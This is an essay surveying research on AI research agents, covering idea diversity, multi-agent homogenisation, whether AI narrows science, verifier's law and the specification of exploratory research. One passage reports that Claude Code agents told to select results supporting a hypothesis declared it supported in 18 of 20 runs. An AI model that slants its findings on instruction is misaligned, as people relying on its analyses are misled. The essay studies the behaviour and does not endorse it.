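The Anthropic agents shared results but otherwise worked alone. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that talk to each other. Their agents, mostly copies of the model DeepSeek-V3, played assigned characters, discussed a research topic over several rounds and then wrote a joint proposal. Each set-up ran 50 times on each of 20 topics, and the study produced more than 10,000 proposals in total.

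The study measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a pool contains. A pool of identical proposals scores 1, and a pool of *n* proposals with nothing in common scores *n*. Five expert annotators compared pairs of pools, and the score matched their judgments in 87% of cases.

Groups of early-career researchers talking as equals scored 8.08, and interdisciplinary panels of experts scored 4.65. Groups with a designated senior leader produced proposals about as narrow as those from groups with no roles. When characters of both kinds talked as equals, the senior ones produced more varied proposals than the junior ones, so seniority alone didn't cause the narrowness. Chen, Tong and colleagues blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy, which led agents to agree with whoever had authority.

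Adding agents barely increased the diversity of ideas, as measured by the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas. As groups grew from three to seven agents, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

The expert panels scored higher for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88 for the junior groups. But a language model gave the scores and nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the study can't show whether the extra variety included anything worth pursuing. Chen, Tong and colleagues also conclude that the collapse arises mainly from how agents interact, not from the models. That conclusion fits DeepSeek-V3 better than GPT-5.1, which stayed within a narrow range of ideas under every character and form of discussion they tried.

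### How alike model-written ideas are

Other evidence suggests that much of the sameness is there before any agents interact. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto published an early comparison of research ideas from a language model with ideas from experts in language processing. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as showing that reviewers could find the model's ideas novel, but that the ideas were less feasible and limited in variety. Novelty ratings can't detect the lack of variety because, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, they judge one idea at a time, so a system can score well while the community's stock of ideas shrinks.

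*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to different companies' models. It compared more than 70 models, found their outputs strikingly similar, and attributed this to training on human preferences, according to *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026). If the outputs are that similar, a community that used several companies' models would get less variety than the number of models suggests.

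Agents can give different names to similar methods. *ResearchGym* (2026) had agents work on continual learning, which means learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. The agents produced methods called SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. All four attach a small trainable add-on to the model and penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. More than 20 runs on this problem followed the same template, although the prompt strongly encouraged agents to consider many ideas and search the literature.

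*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared whole sets of model-written research proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. Six models wrote over 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. The diversity measure breaks each idea into parts, such as its problem and its approach, and calculates the share of parts that no similar proposal repeats, with more weight on parts that are rarely shared. For machine-learning systems, the human papers scored 85.0, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 16.9 and Llama 4 Scout scored 34.9 when agents had no assigned topic.

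Assigning topics closed much of this gap. When each agent received a topic and could read earlier proposals, the two models' scores rose to 53.3 and 71.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 80.7, almost the human level. But the proposals still rarely resembled the research people went on to do. Idea matching, the share of human papers' content that at least one proposal covered, averaged 18% of the level human papers reached among themselves. It levelled off well below the human figure even in populations up to 17 times larger.

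An idea that nobody pursued in 2026 may be ahead of its time, since the human papers cover only eight months. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. The proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings. Experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, as supporters of golden tickets assume, but the result is still evidence against treating a high diversity score as a sign of many overlooked opportunities.

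### Where copies did differ

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found much more variety. They reused an earlier project in which 73 human teams had analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the same question, with no memory of earlier runs and no forum.

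A statistical analysis involves dozens of choices, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the overlap between two analyses by dividing the number of choices they share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was about 0.45 for pairs of Claude Code analyses and for pairs of human analyses, but 0.70 for pairs of Codex analyses. Claude Code ran 1,058 analyses in its 20 attempts, compared with 359 for Codex and 342 for 20 randomly chosen human teams. Most estimates from both agents were close to the human ones.

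So copies of a model need not all do the same thing. But many of Claude Code's analyses were repeated checks of a single preferred analysis. Its largest group of identical analyses had 18 members, while the largest human group had three. Both agents also varied less than people in their choice of countries to study. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as the best-known earlier paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

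The copies' judgements were less independent than their methods. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, it rose only from 3 to 5. An instruction that sways one copy tends to sway the rest, and 20 copies that agree for this reason provide much less evidence than 20 people who agree.

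The lack of a score may explain some of the variety, since these agents had no number to raise and no leader to copy. Experiments on optimisation are consistent with this. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) found that searches which build on earlier results produce less varied candidates than independent parallel attempts, although some form of building on results usually scored higher. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight independent agents on one task settled into five different groups of ideas and stayed there, and their scores levelled off at substantially different values even with much more computing time. Random differences at the start can evidently spread copies out, but they don't help a copy that starts with poor ideas.

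### Variety instead of taste

Critics of automated research often say that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues reply that if results are the only test of taste, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". Agents succeeded with several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Anthropic adds that the volume of ideas may make up for poor judgement.

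This is plausible for a problem like theirs, where a training run took less than two hours and a server returned the score. An agent can then try ten poor ideas for every good one and lose little. It is less plausible when each attempt takes months or nobody can score the result. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied started with good ideas but dropped them after weak tests, and generating more ideas would not have fixed that failure of taste. Running more copies is also an inefficient way to get variety. In the 1% example, going from nine copies to 90 would raise the chance that at least one tries the rare method from 9% to 60%, and *IdeaTaste* found that larger populations soon stopped helping.

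### Assigning directions

Assigned directions have been studied more than any other remedy, with mixed results. They helped in April and raised the diversity scores in *IdeaTaste*. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave 30 runs one human-written idea each as a starting point, and these did about as well as 30 runs that chose their own. Giving five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help either.

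The two Anthropic studies differ in ways that could explain this. The April directions were vague, while in August the agents had to implement a specific proposal faithfully before changing it. For sycophancy, the literature already contained a method that worked well after refinement, so the agents lost little by all choosing it. For weak-to-strong supervision, the best published method had recovered only 0.23 of the gap, so converging on a familiar idea probably hurt results more. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the August agents also ran on a stronger model.

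Xu and colleagues tested a system that assigns research directions to people. It generates several ideas suited to each researcher's past work, then picks one per person, penalizing ideas that resemble those it has already given to others. Across 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.663 to 0.608, and the ideas kept 99.9% of their rated fit. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that some of the overlap in an idea service is unnecessary, since the system could remove it with almost no loss of fit.

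### Mixing models and limiting what they share

*EULER* (2026) compared teams with the same total budget on mathematical discovery. A single agent averaged 9.6 verified results, several copies of one model in different roles averaged 11.1, and a team of different models averaged 12.8. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two agents as different as the experiment allowed outperformed 16 identical ones in voting and debate, though it measured the accuracy of answers, not research.

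*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) examines why mixing models might help. It ran Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation tasks that a program could score. In a controlled test on three of them, mixing the models raised the score by 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. But nearly all of the gain came from one task, on which GPT-4o gave the same fairly good answer every time. Without that task the gain fell to 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mixing seems to help here by preventing complete failure, since each model failed completely on at least one task and the mixed team never did.

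The benefit of mixing depended on what the agents showed each other. The table gives the change in score when agents interacted instead of working independently.

| Form of interaction | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the last one's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| One agent plans, others execute | −0.163 | −0.145 |
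| Independent proposals, then one synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

When agents read complete solutions, their next proposals became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.315 to 0.229 within one round. Copies of one model lose little diversity this way because they start out similar, and they gain from refining each other's work. A mixed team, however, loses the differences it was assembled for. Agents can avoid this loss by making their proposals independently, much as Zollman's ring network protects a minority view. Chen, Tong and colleagues likewise found that agents started with the most varied ideas when they wrote them down before any discussion.

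Sharing findings still seems to help copies that are trying to raise a score. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum in their sycophancy experiment, the share of the safety gap that the team closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they ran each condition only once, and repeated runs differed by more than this drop. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings, and copying everything to every agent worked best. Ann and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they haven't tested, in which agents share scores, descriptions of methods or causes of failure but not whole solutions.

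*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) warns that a team can be too diverse, and that members of mixed teams may need to reason differently while keeping their output consistent. *Fork-and-Flush* improves a single line of work. It periodically copies an agent's files to several successors with empty conversation histories, lets each continue for a fixed time, and keeps the one with the highest score. The successors aren't tied to the earlier conversation, but the method doesn't preserve rival approaches because it discards all the other branches.

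People may be another source of variety. Lai and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people set up and steer. Over several weeks, the posts of about 30,000 active agents became less varied, and the agents became slightly more like one another. The owners of the minority that stayed distinctive tended to value novelty, supply unusual material from their own lives and interests, and change that material when the output became repetitive. Intervening more often made no difference by itself. These are associations, drawn partly from 11 interviews and a survey of 53 owners, and Moltbook isn't a research community. They do fit the April experiment, in which the one team that kept its variety had members who had each received something different from a person.

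## Whether delegating checkable problems narrows inquiry

Giving each agent a different direction can stop a team from trying the same method nine times, but in those experiments somebody had already picked each team's problem. Across a laboratory or a whole science, the choice of problems probably matters more than the choice of methods. Agents may change which problems scientists choose, even without proposing any themselves, because they are much more useful on some problems than on others.

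### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. For a claim about diet, such as that people should eat only bison and broccoli, it's the other way round, because anyone can propose it and testing it would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

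1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A checker needs only seconds for each solution.
3. It can check many solutions at once.
4. Its verdict closely tracks the true quality of the solution.
5. It can rank solutions by degree, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, because a system that learns by trial and error learns more when verdicts are fast and accurate. He uses the word "proportional" loosely, since he measures nothing. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he also says a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have failed.

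A theorem stated in Lean has every property except the last. Wei's remedy is to average the pass-or-fail results over many problems, which works for training a model on thousands of theorems but doesn't help a search for one particular proof. Open problems in mathematics still suit agents well, because the question has already been stated and a correct proof is worth having even if the method is useless for anything else. Wei makes this point about AlphaEvolve, using the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one, where people want a good solution even if the program that finds it is overfitted to that problem.

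In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A month earlier, in *Research acceleration*, the company said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that "people still set our research priorities". People may choose different questions, though, once well-defined work takes little effort.

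The set of checkable problems can also grow. Wei notes that somebody can do the work of checking in advance by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that the practice of checking AI-written proofs with Lean will spread to other knowledge work, and imagines documents that come with a checklist that several language models have ticked. One item on his list is that the central idea is novel, but a model's rating of novelty would only be a proxy metric.

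Verifier's law describes what AI systems can learn, not whether scientists then move towards the problems those systems can learn to solve. The best-known evidence on scientists' choices comes from the record of published papers.

### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published by Hao, Xu and colleagues in January 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers often develop AI methods instead of applying them.

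The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. They trained it first on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, then on papers from a longer list of venues that the first version had rated as mostly about AI. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 220 papers from each field, and the model's classifications matched their labels well (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and nothing else). The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

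Scientists who used AI did better on every career measure in the study. The published figures differ considerably from those in its first preprint, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024).

| AI users compared with other scientists | Preprint, 2024 | *Nature*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Papers published | 1.67 times as many | 3.02 times as many |
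| Citations received | 3.16 times as many | 4.84 times as many |
| Years sooner that they led a project | 4 | 1.37 |

Both versions find a difference in the same direction, but the estimates are rough because they change this much with the data and methods. They also don't show that AI caused the difference, since ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues partly address this concern by finding that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, although they say they cannot fully establish causation.

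To measure how much ground the papers cover, they converted each title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers, much as He and colleagues did with the descriptions of agents' edits. If a batch of papers has positions *p*₁ to *pₙ* and average position *c*, its "knowledge extent" is

KE = max ‖*pᵢ* − *c*‖,

the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, compared the two extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

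A single outlying paper can determine the extent. If five papers lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 on a line, their centre is at 4 and their extent is 10, but without the last paper the extent is 1.5. Hao and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the papers' distribution, which depends on all of them, and the AI papers were more concentrated by this measure too.

Their other main result concerns how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. If *n* papers cite it and *k* pairs of them cite each other, the follow-on engagement is 2*k*/(*n*(*n* − 1)), the share of possible links that exist. Ten citing papers have 45 possible links, so nine actual links give 20%. For AI papers the figure was 22% lower on average, which in this example would mean about seven links instead of nine. Hao and colleagues describe the pattern as a star, with many papers linked to one famous result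 and few linked to each other. They also compared 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same work. The closest pairs that didn't cite each other were much closer in subject than the closest pairs that did, so some groups were probably doing overlapping work without knowing it.

The best predictor of where scientists used AI was how much data a topic had. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to AI use. In Zhao (2026), *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, the team suggests a feedback loop in which popular problems lead people to build large data sets, the data sets make AI attractive, and the advances draw more scientists to the same problems. Hao and colleagues warn that science could get stuck on "local maxima of scientific explanation and prediction", which is the worry about hill climbing applied to whole fields.

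### A narrower group of papers or a narrower science

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers make up 0.75% of the literature and can be narrower than the rest without narrowing the whole. Science would narrow only if AI papers replaced work that would have covered more ground, and the study can't show what their authors would otherwise have written.

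The most detailed criticism comes from a reader's comment on the blog Programmable Mutter. The reader, who works at Google DeepMind and so has an interest in the answer, points out that the classifier picks papers with a shared technical vocabulary, such as "neural network". The measure of breadth uses the same titles and abstracts, so these papers will lie closer together whatever they are about. AI also suits only some topics to begin with. Another reader objects that Hao and colleagues count principal component analysis and logistic regression as AI, although both are decades-old statistical techniques.

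The objection about definitions matters here because it means most of the study is about data analysis from before 2023, when nobody had research agents. Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the generative period preliminary. The objection about vocabulary could explain some of the contraction, which could be tested by deleting the names of methods from the abstracts and measuring again. It can't explain the fall in engagement, which is measured from citations, but that fall may have another explanation. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing other papers. Oncologists and geologists who find the same method useful will all cite it but have no reason to cite each other.

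Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used a different method on 227 million works in 46 fields. Their language model extracted the sentences about methods from each abstract and decided whether any of the methods was AI. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of the AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of the other papers. Papers that used other methods were no more concentrated than papers with no stated method. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one classifier, but it could still arise because AI suits only some topics. They also found AI in 7.6% of nearly 348,000 articles from one journal when they read the full text, compared with 2.1% when they read only the abstracts. If that holds elsewhere, studies based on abstracts miss most of the papers that use AI and group them with the papers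 that don't.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, come closer to contradicting the idea that AI narrows research. Across more than a million papers, those that used AI were between 5.5 and 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on measures that combine novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a problem did better at introducing new terms. AI could still narrow research overall, since each paper can be unusual while the papers as a group are alike, as happened when reviewers rated model-written ideas one at a time. Ding and colleagues also cite a study of NIH proposals in which those written with AI help were more likely to win funding but less distinctive. That study covers more recent AI than support vector machines,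 but it concerns writing with AI, not delegating experiments to it.

*Claims about AI and science* (2026), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that the contraction "does not have to be a negative". Hao and colleagues accept part of this, since overlapping work helps scientists replicate results and turn them into practical solutions. The contraction becomes a problem if nobody is left working elsewhere. Evans, one of Hao's coauthors, calls that "a public goods problem" in an interview on the public radio station WYSO (2026). He says it may keep scientists from starting new research on subjects such as rare diseases and water scarcity.

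### Looking under the streetlight

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where looking is easiest. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero studied whether accurate data about some projects can leave people worse off than no data. In their online experiment, volunteers chose among projects of unknown value, and some learned the true value of one project in advance. When that project was good but not the best, individuals earned about a sixth less than people with no data, and the group's chance of finding the best project fell by roughly half.

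A small example with invented numbers shows why. Five researchers each choose one of ten projects: one worth 100, one worth 60 and eight worth 50. If they choose at random, each expects 56, and the chance that at least one of them finds the project worth 100 is 41%. Now suppose everyone learns which project is worth 60. The other projects are worth 55.6 on average, so each researcher sensibly chooses the 60. Each gets more in this round than they would expect from choosing at random, but nobody finds the best project, which all five could have worked on in later rounds.

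The information was true, so checking it more carefully wouldn't have helped. A score that a program can compute has the same effect if it shows the value of one kind of work in advance. However, the experiment involved choosing among a few projects over a short time, and real scientists can spend resources to learn about a neglected area.

AI can also widen research by supplying data where there was none. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a study by Hill and Stein, who found that after AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of proteins that nobody had mapped, basic research on those proteins rose relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This result agrees with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI work follows data, and it supports the advice of the psychologist Zhicheng Lin, whom Zhao quotes, to build large data sets for fields that lack them.

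The problem is harder if scientists can't tell that their field has narrowed. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three illusions that AI tools may encourage. Scientists may believe they understand something better than they do because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test. And they may think a tool has no point of view when it reflects its makers and its training data. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will produce more research but understand less.

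This argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but researchers could test for the illusion about hypotheses. They could ask scientists in a field to list its most important open questions, without mentioning AI, and then compare the list with the questions that the field's AI projects address. If the scientists believe that the projects cover most of the list when they don't, the illusion is real. It would need a different remedy from the streetlight effect, because scientists who search where it is easiest to look may know that they are neglecting other questions.

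### The hours that delegation frees

Wen and colleagues, whose nine agents at Anthropic beat the human baseline on weak-to-strong supervision, argue that delegating checkable problems should broaden inquiry. There are more promising research directions than people to work on them, so time researchers spend on well-specified problems is taken from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can spend that time on those bets.

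The argument is plausible, but Wen and colleagues give no figures for what people did with the hours they saved. People could spend those hours making more problems checkable. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. That takes judgement, but its purpose is to supply the agents with work. A laboratory that needs less labour could also hire fewer people, leaving no spare hours for other research. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams.

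### Substitutes or complements

Economists would say that the dispute turns on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one kind of research can take the place of the other. Take a toy model with invented numbers. A research community spends 40% of its effort on checkable problems and 60% on vague ones, and agents then make an hour of checkable work ten times as productive without affecting vague work. If σ is constant and the community divides its hours to get the most value, the new checkable share *s* satisfies

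*s*/(1 − *s*) = (0.4/0.6) × 10^(σ − 1).

Delegation lets an hour of checkable work produce more, which attracts effort, but it also makes checkable results more plentiful, so each extra one is worth less. These effects cancel when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of research, equals 1. Effort moves toward checkable work when σ is above 1 and the two kinds are substitutes, and away from it when σ is below 1 and they are complements.

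| Elasticity | Share of effort on checkable problems | Checkable output | Vague output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 17% | 4.4 times as much | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 | 40% | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 (substitutes) | 68% | 17 times as much | about half as much |

The argument that delegating checkable problems frees scientists' time for open-ended work assumes that the two kinds of research are complements, while the fear of narrowing assumes that they are substitutes. Science as a whole probably needs both, since checkable problems often come from a vague question that somebody has worked on for years. But a scientist who needs publications can easily replace a vague project with a checkable one, because a hiring committee counts the papers from either. The two kinds of research could therefore be complements for science as a whole even if individual scientists treat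 them as substitutes.

In the worst case, σ is 0.5 for science but scientists move their effort as if it were 1.5. They then put 68% of their effort into checkable problems, and the total value of research in the model falls 12% below its level before agents, even though the agents are ten times as productive. The total falls because vague research has become the bottleneck and fewer people are doing it. If scientists had kept 40% of their effort on checkable problems, the total would have risen by 56%, and with the best split it would have risen by 89%.

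The model leaves out the possibility that agents also improve at vague work. Only the gain in checkable work relative to vague work matters, so if agents made vague work three times as productive, the checkable share would be less extreme, at 55% with substitutes and 27% with complements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to fill in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental work, and only sufficiently capable AI makes them more adventurous. Evidence from today's agents may therefore not hold for later ones.

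The equation can be rearranged to give the elasticity, σ, by dividing the logarithm of the change in the effort ratio by the logarithm of the relative gain in productivity, then adding 1. If agents made checkable work ten times as productive and its share of effort rose from 40% to 50%, the effort ratio would have grown by a factor of 1.5 and σ would be about 1.18. Published papers can't be used to measure effort, because vague projects take longer and produce fewer papers. Settling the matter would require records of how researchers spent their hours before and after they got agents. Someone who doesn't know the projects' dates would have to sort them into checkable and vague by asking whether a test of success could have been written on the first day. Ideally, some groups would get agents earlier than others for arbitrary reasons, so that a general trend in the field couldn't be mistaken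 for an effect of the agents.

This would measure the σ of careers, which is how scientists behave. A funder could measure the σ of science by tracking how many worthwhile checkable problems in a field are still unsolved. If agents solve them faster than people pose new ones, and the new ones become less interesting each year, the field has too few people asking vague questions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the best position to collect both kinds of data, because their researchers have had strong agents longest and the agents' work is already on record.

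## Whether exploratory research can be specified

Agents are most useful on problems that people can state in advance, so how far exploratory research falls behind other research depends partly on whether people can write instructions for it. Instructions can specify the result, the standard for judging whether a result is interesting, or the search procedure. Kennedy specified a result when he asked for a moon landing. A journal editor applies a standard without knowing what authors will submit, and a surveyor mapping unknown country follows a procedure.

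### Describing what nobody has found

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is. Meno asks how he can look for it, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma: people have no need to look for what they already know, and they can't look for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

Later in the dialogue Socrates asks a boy to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2 feet long. The boy tries sides of 4 feet, which give 16 square feet, and then 3 feet, which give 9. He can see that both are wrong before he knows the right answer, because the area has to be 8.

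The philosopher Thomas Nickles generalized this point in *What Is a Problem That We May Solve It?* (1981), where he defined a problem as the conditions on its solution plus the demand to find it. People can know the conditions without knowing the solution, so the dilemma fails. A checkable target is then a problem whose conditions a program can test. Virtue is a harder problem than the square because people also disagree about its conditions.

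Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, listed in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) what a problem needs before a machine can work on it. The requirements include a definite test for any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply the test, and a space that represents the start, the goal and every state in between. Few real problems meet them all. An architect's client may supply only a budget and some preferences, and the architect adds conditions along the way, such as when a choice of heating system limits the layout. At any moment the architect is working on a small, well-structured problem, but the problem keeps changing. An agent could work this way too, if somebody or something decides which conditions to add.

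Scientists sometimes begin experimenting without a theory, and in some cases without even the concepts to describe what they see. Friedrich Steinle, a historian of science, calls this exploratory experimentation in *Entering New Fields* (1997). One of his cases is André-Marie Ampère. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire carrying an electric current deflects a compass needle. Physicists were used to forces that attract or repel, but this needle swung one way above the wire and the other way below it. Ampère tried the needle in many positions, cancelled out the Earth's magnetism, and found that the needle settles at right angles to the wire. To state which way it points, he imagined a person lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet. The needle's north pole points to that person's left.

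Nobody could have set this result as a target beforehand, because "left of the current" wasn't yet a concept. Ampère's procedure is much easier to specify. Steinle's guidelines for such work include varying many conditions, identifying which are indispensable and which only modify the effect, looking for stable rules, and finding a way to express them. Within weeks Ampère was also testing hypotheses in the ordinary way. He suspected that magnets contain circular currents, so he tested whether coils of wire would attract each other as magnets do.

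Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, acknowledge a similar limit for automated search. Their definition of discovery excludes problems for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the evaluation procedure or the objective. For the remaining problems, they use "exploration" for testing candidates that the search can already propose, and "discovery" for making new kinds of candidate available. Their system combines a language model with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score and how uncertain the prediction is. On Karpathy's training task, it improved the score 2.4 times as much as a language model alone. But that task, like their tests on antibodies and other molecules, had a fixed measure of success. Ampère had to find new terms for the question as well as the new kinds of answer that the system could find. Shahhosseini and colleagues call changes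 to the conceptual space itself "transformational" creativity, and report that it remains elusive for language models.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

If nobody can describe the result, instructions could still state what would make one worth having. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal standard. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of items, such as a laboratory's papers, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The sequence is novel if, for every *t* and every later item *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with

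ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).

It is learnable if seeing more items always helps, so that for *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

A system is open-ended for that observer if its sequence is both novel and learnable. The invented errors below illustrate these conditions. A novel sequence has larger errors in the second column than in the first, and a learnable one has smaller errors in the third column than in the second.

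| Sequence | Error on item 20 after 5 items | Error on item 40 after 5 items | Error on item 40 after 15 items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that build on one another | 15 | 35 | 25 | novel and learnable |
| A television showing one of ten channels at random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | learnable only |
| A television that somebody keeps retuning arbitrarily | 4 | 6 | 6 | novel only |
| A theory that is complete after ten items | 5 | 5 | 0 | learnable only |

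The random television fails the test for novelty even though nobody can predict it. Even the best possible observer has an error of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on every item. Hughes and colleagues say that the novelty disappears once the observer has learned the odds. But by their formula there was never any novelty, because an observer who stops learning at any point will find all later items equally hard to predict.

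A finished theory is novel to a student only until the last chapter of the textbook. Hughes and colleagues give the similar example of an oracle that knows perfect play in Go and would find nothing new in successive versions of a program that learns the game. Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer, and for AI, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers.

The definition excludes noise and repetition, much as a reward for learning progress does, but it leaves the choice of what matters to the observer. Hughes and colleagues write that the interesting features of an item are those the observer decides are useful to learn about, and that the measure of error represents this decision. They also require the observer to fix the measure without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output, invent a sequence and declare the system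 open-ended. But Ampère changed what he was trying to predict after seeing how the needle behaved. A rule that allowed such changes would fit exploratory work better, but it would also let an observer cheat by inventing a sequence.

The definition is also hard to use as an instruction because it applies to a whole sequence, so it can't settle whether a single finding deserves attention. A system can meet the definition without fully covering its subject. Hughes and colleagues point to Go programs of superhuman strength that lose to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. They also warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

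### Taste as something to train

*OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, without defining interestingness. The reasoning is that people find words like "worthwhile" hard to define or measure, but a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may have learned how they use them. The model's answers steer an agent towards tasks that are both interesting and learnable. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a language model to invent the tasks. The model sees only a few related tasks when it invents a new one, since the whole archive wouldn't fit in its context. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from the archive and asks a model whether the new one is interesting by comparison, much as a researcher with a new idea checks the literature.

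Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, train a model on the scientific community's judgment, as measured by citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations, and rewarded the model for picking that paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% on a test of 1,000 pairs, where an answer counted only if it was correct with the papers in either order. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, and chance could explain the difference between the two models. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and training still helped when the researchers matched pairs by author or topic.

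They then used a smaller judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas. The model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. When the judge had no training on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the gain above 50% therefore came from optimising for a language model's preferences, not from the judge's citation training. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas.

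They also acknowledge that citations can miss work whose importance emerges late, which is a serious limitation if the goal is to find neglected stepping stones. A judge trained on papers from the early 2000s would probably have rated neural networks poorly. Researchers could test this by training a judge only on papers up to some year, then having it rate papers from that time that became influential decades later.

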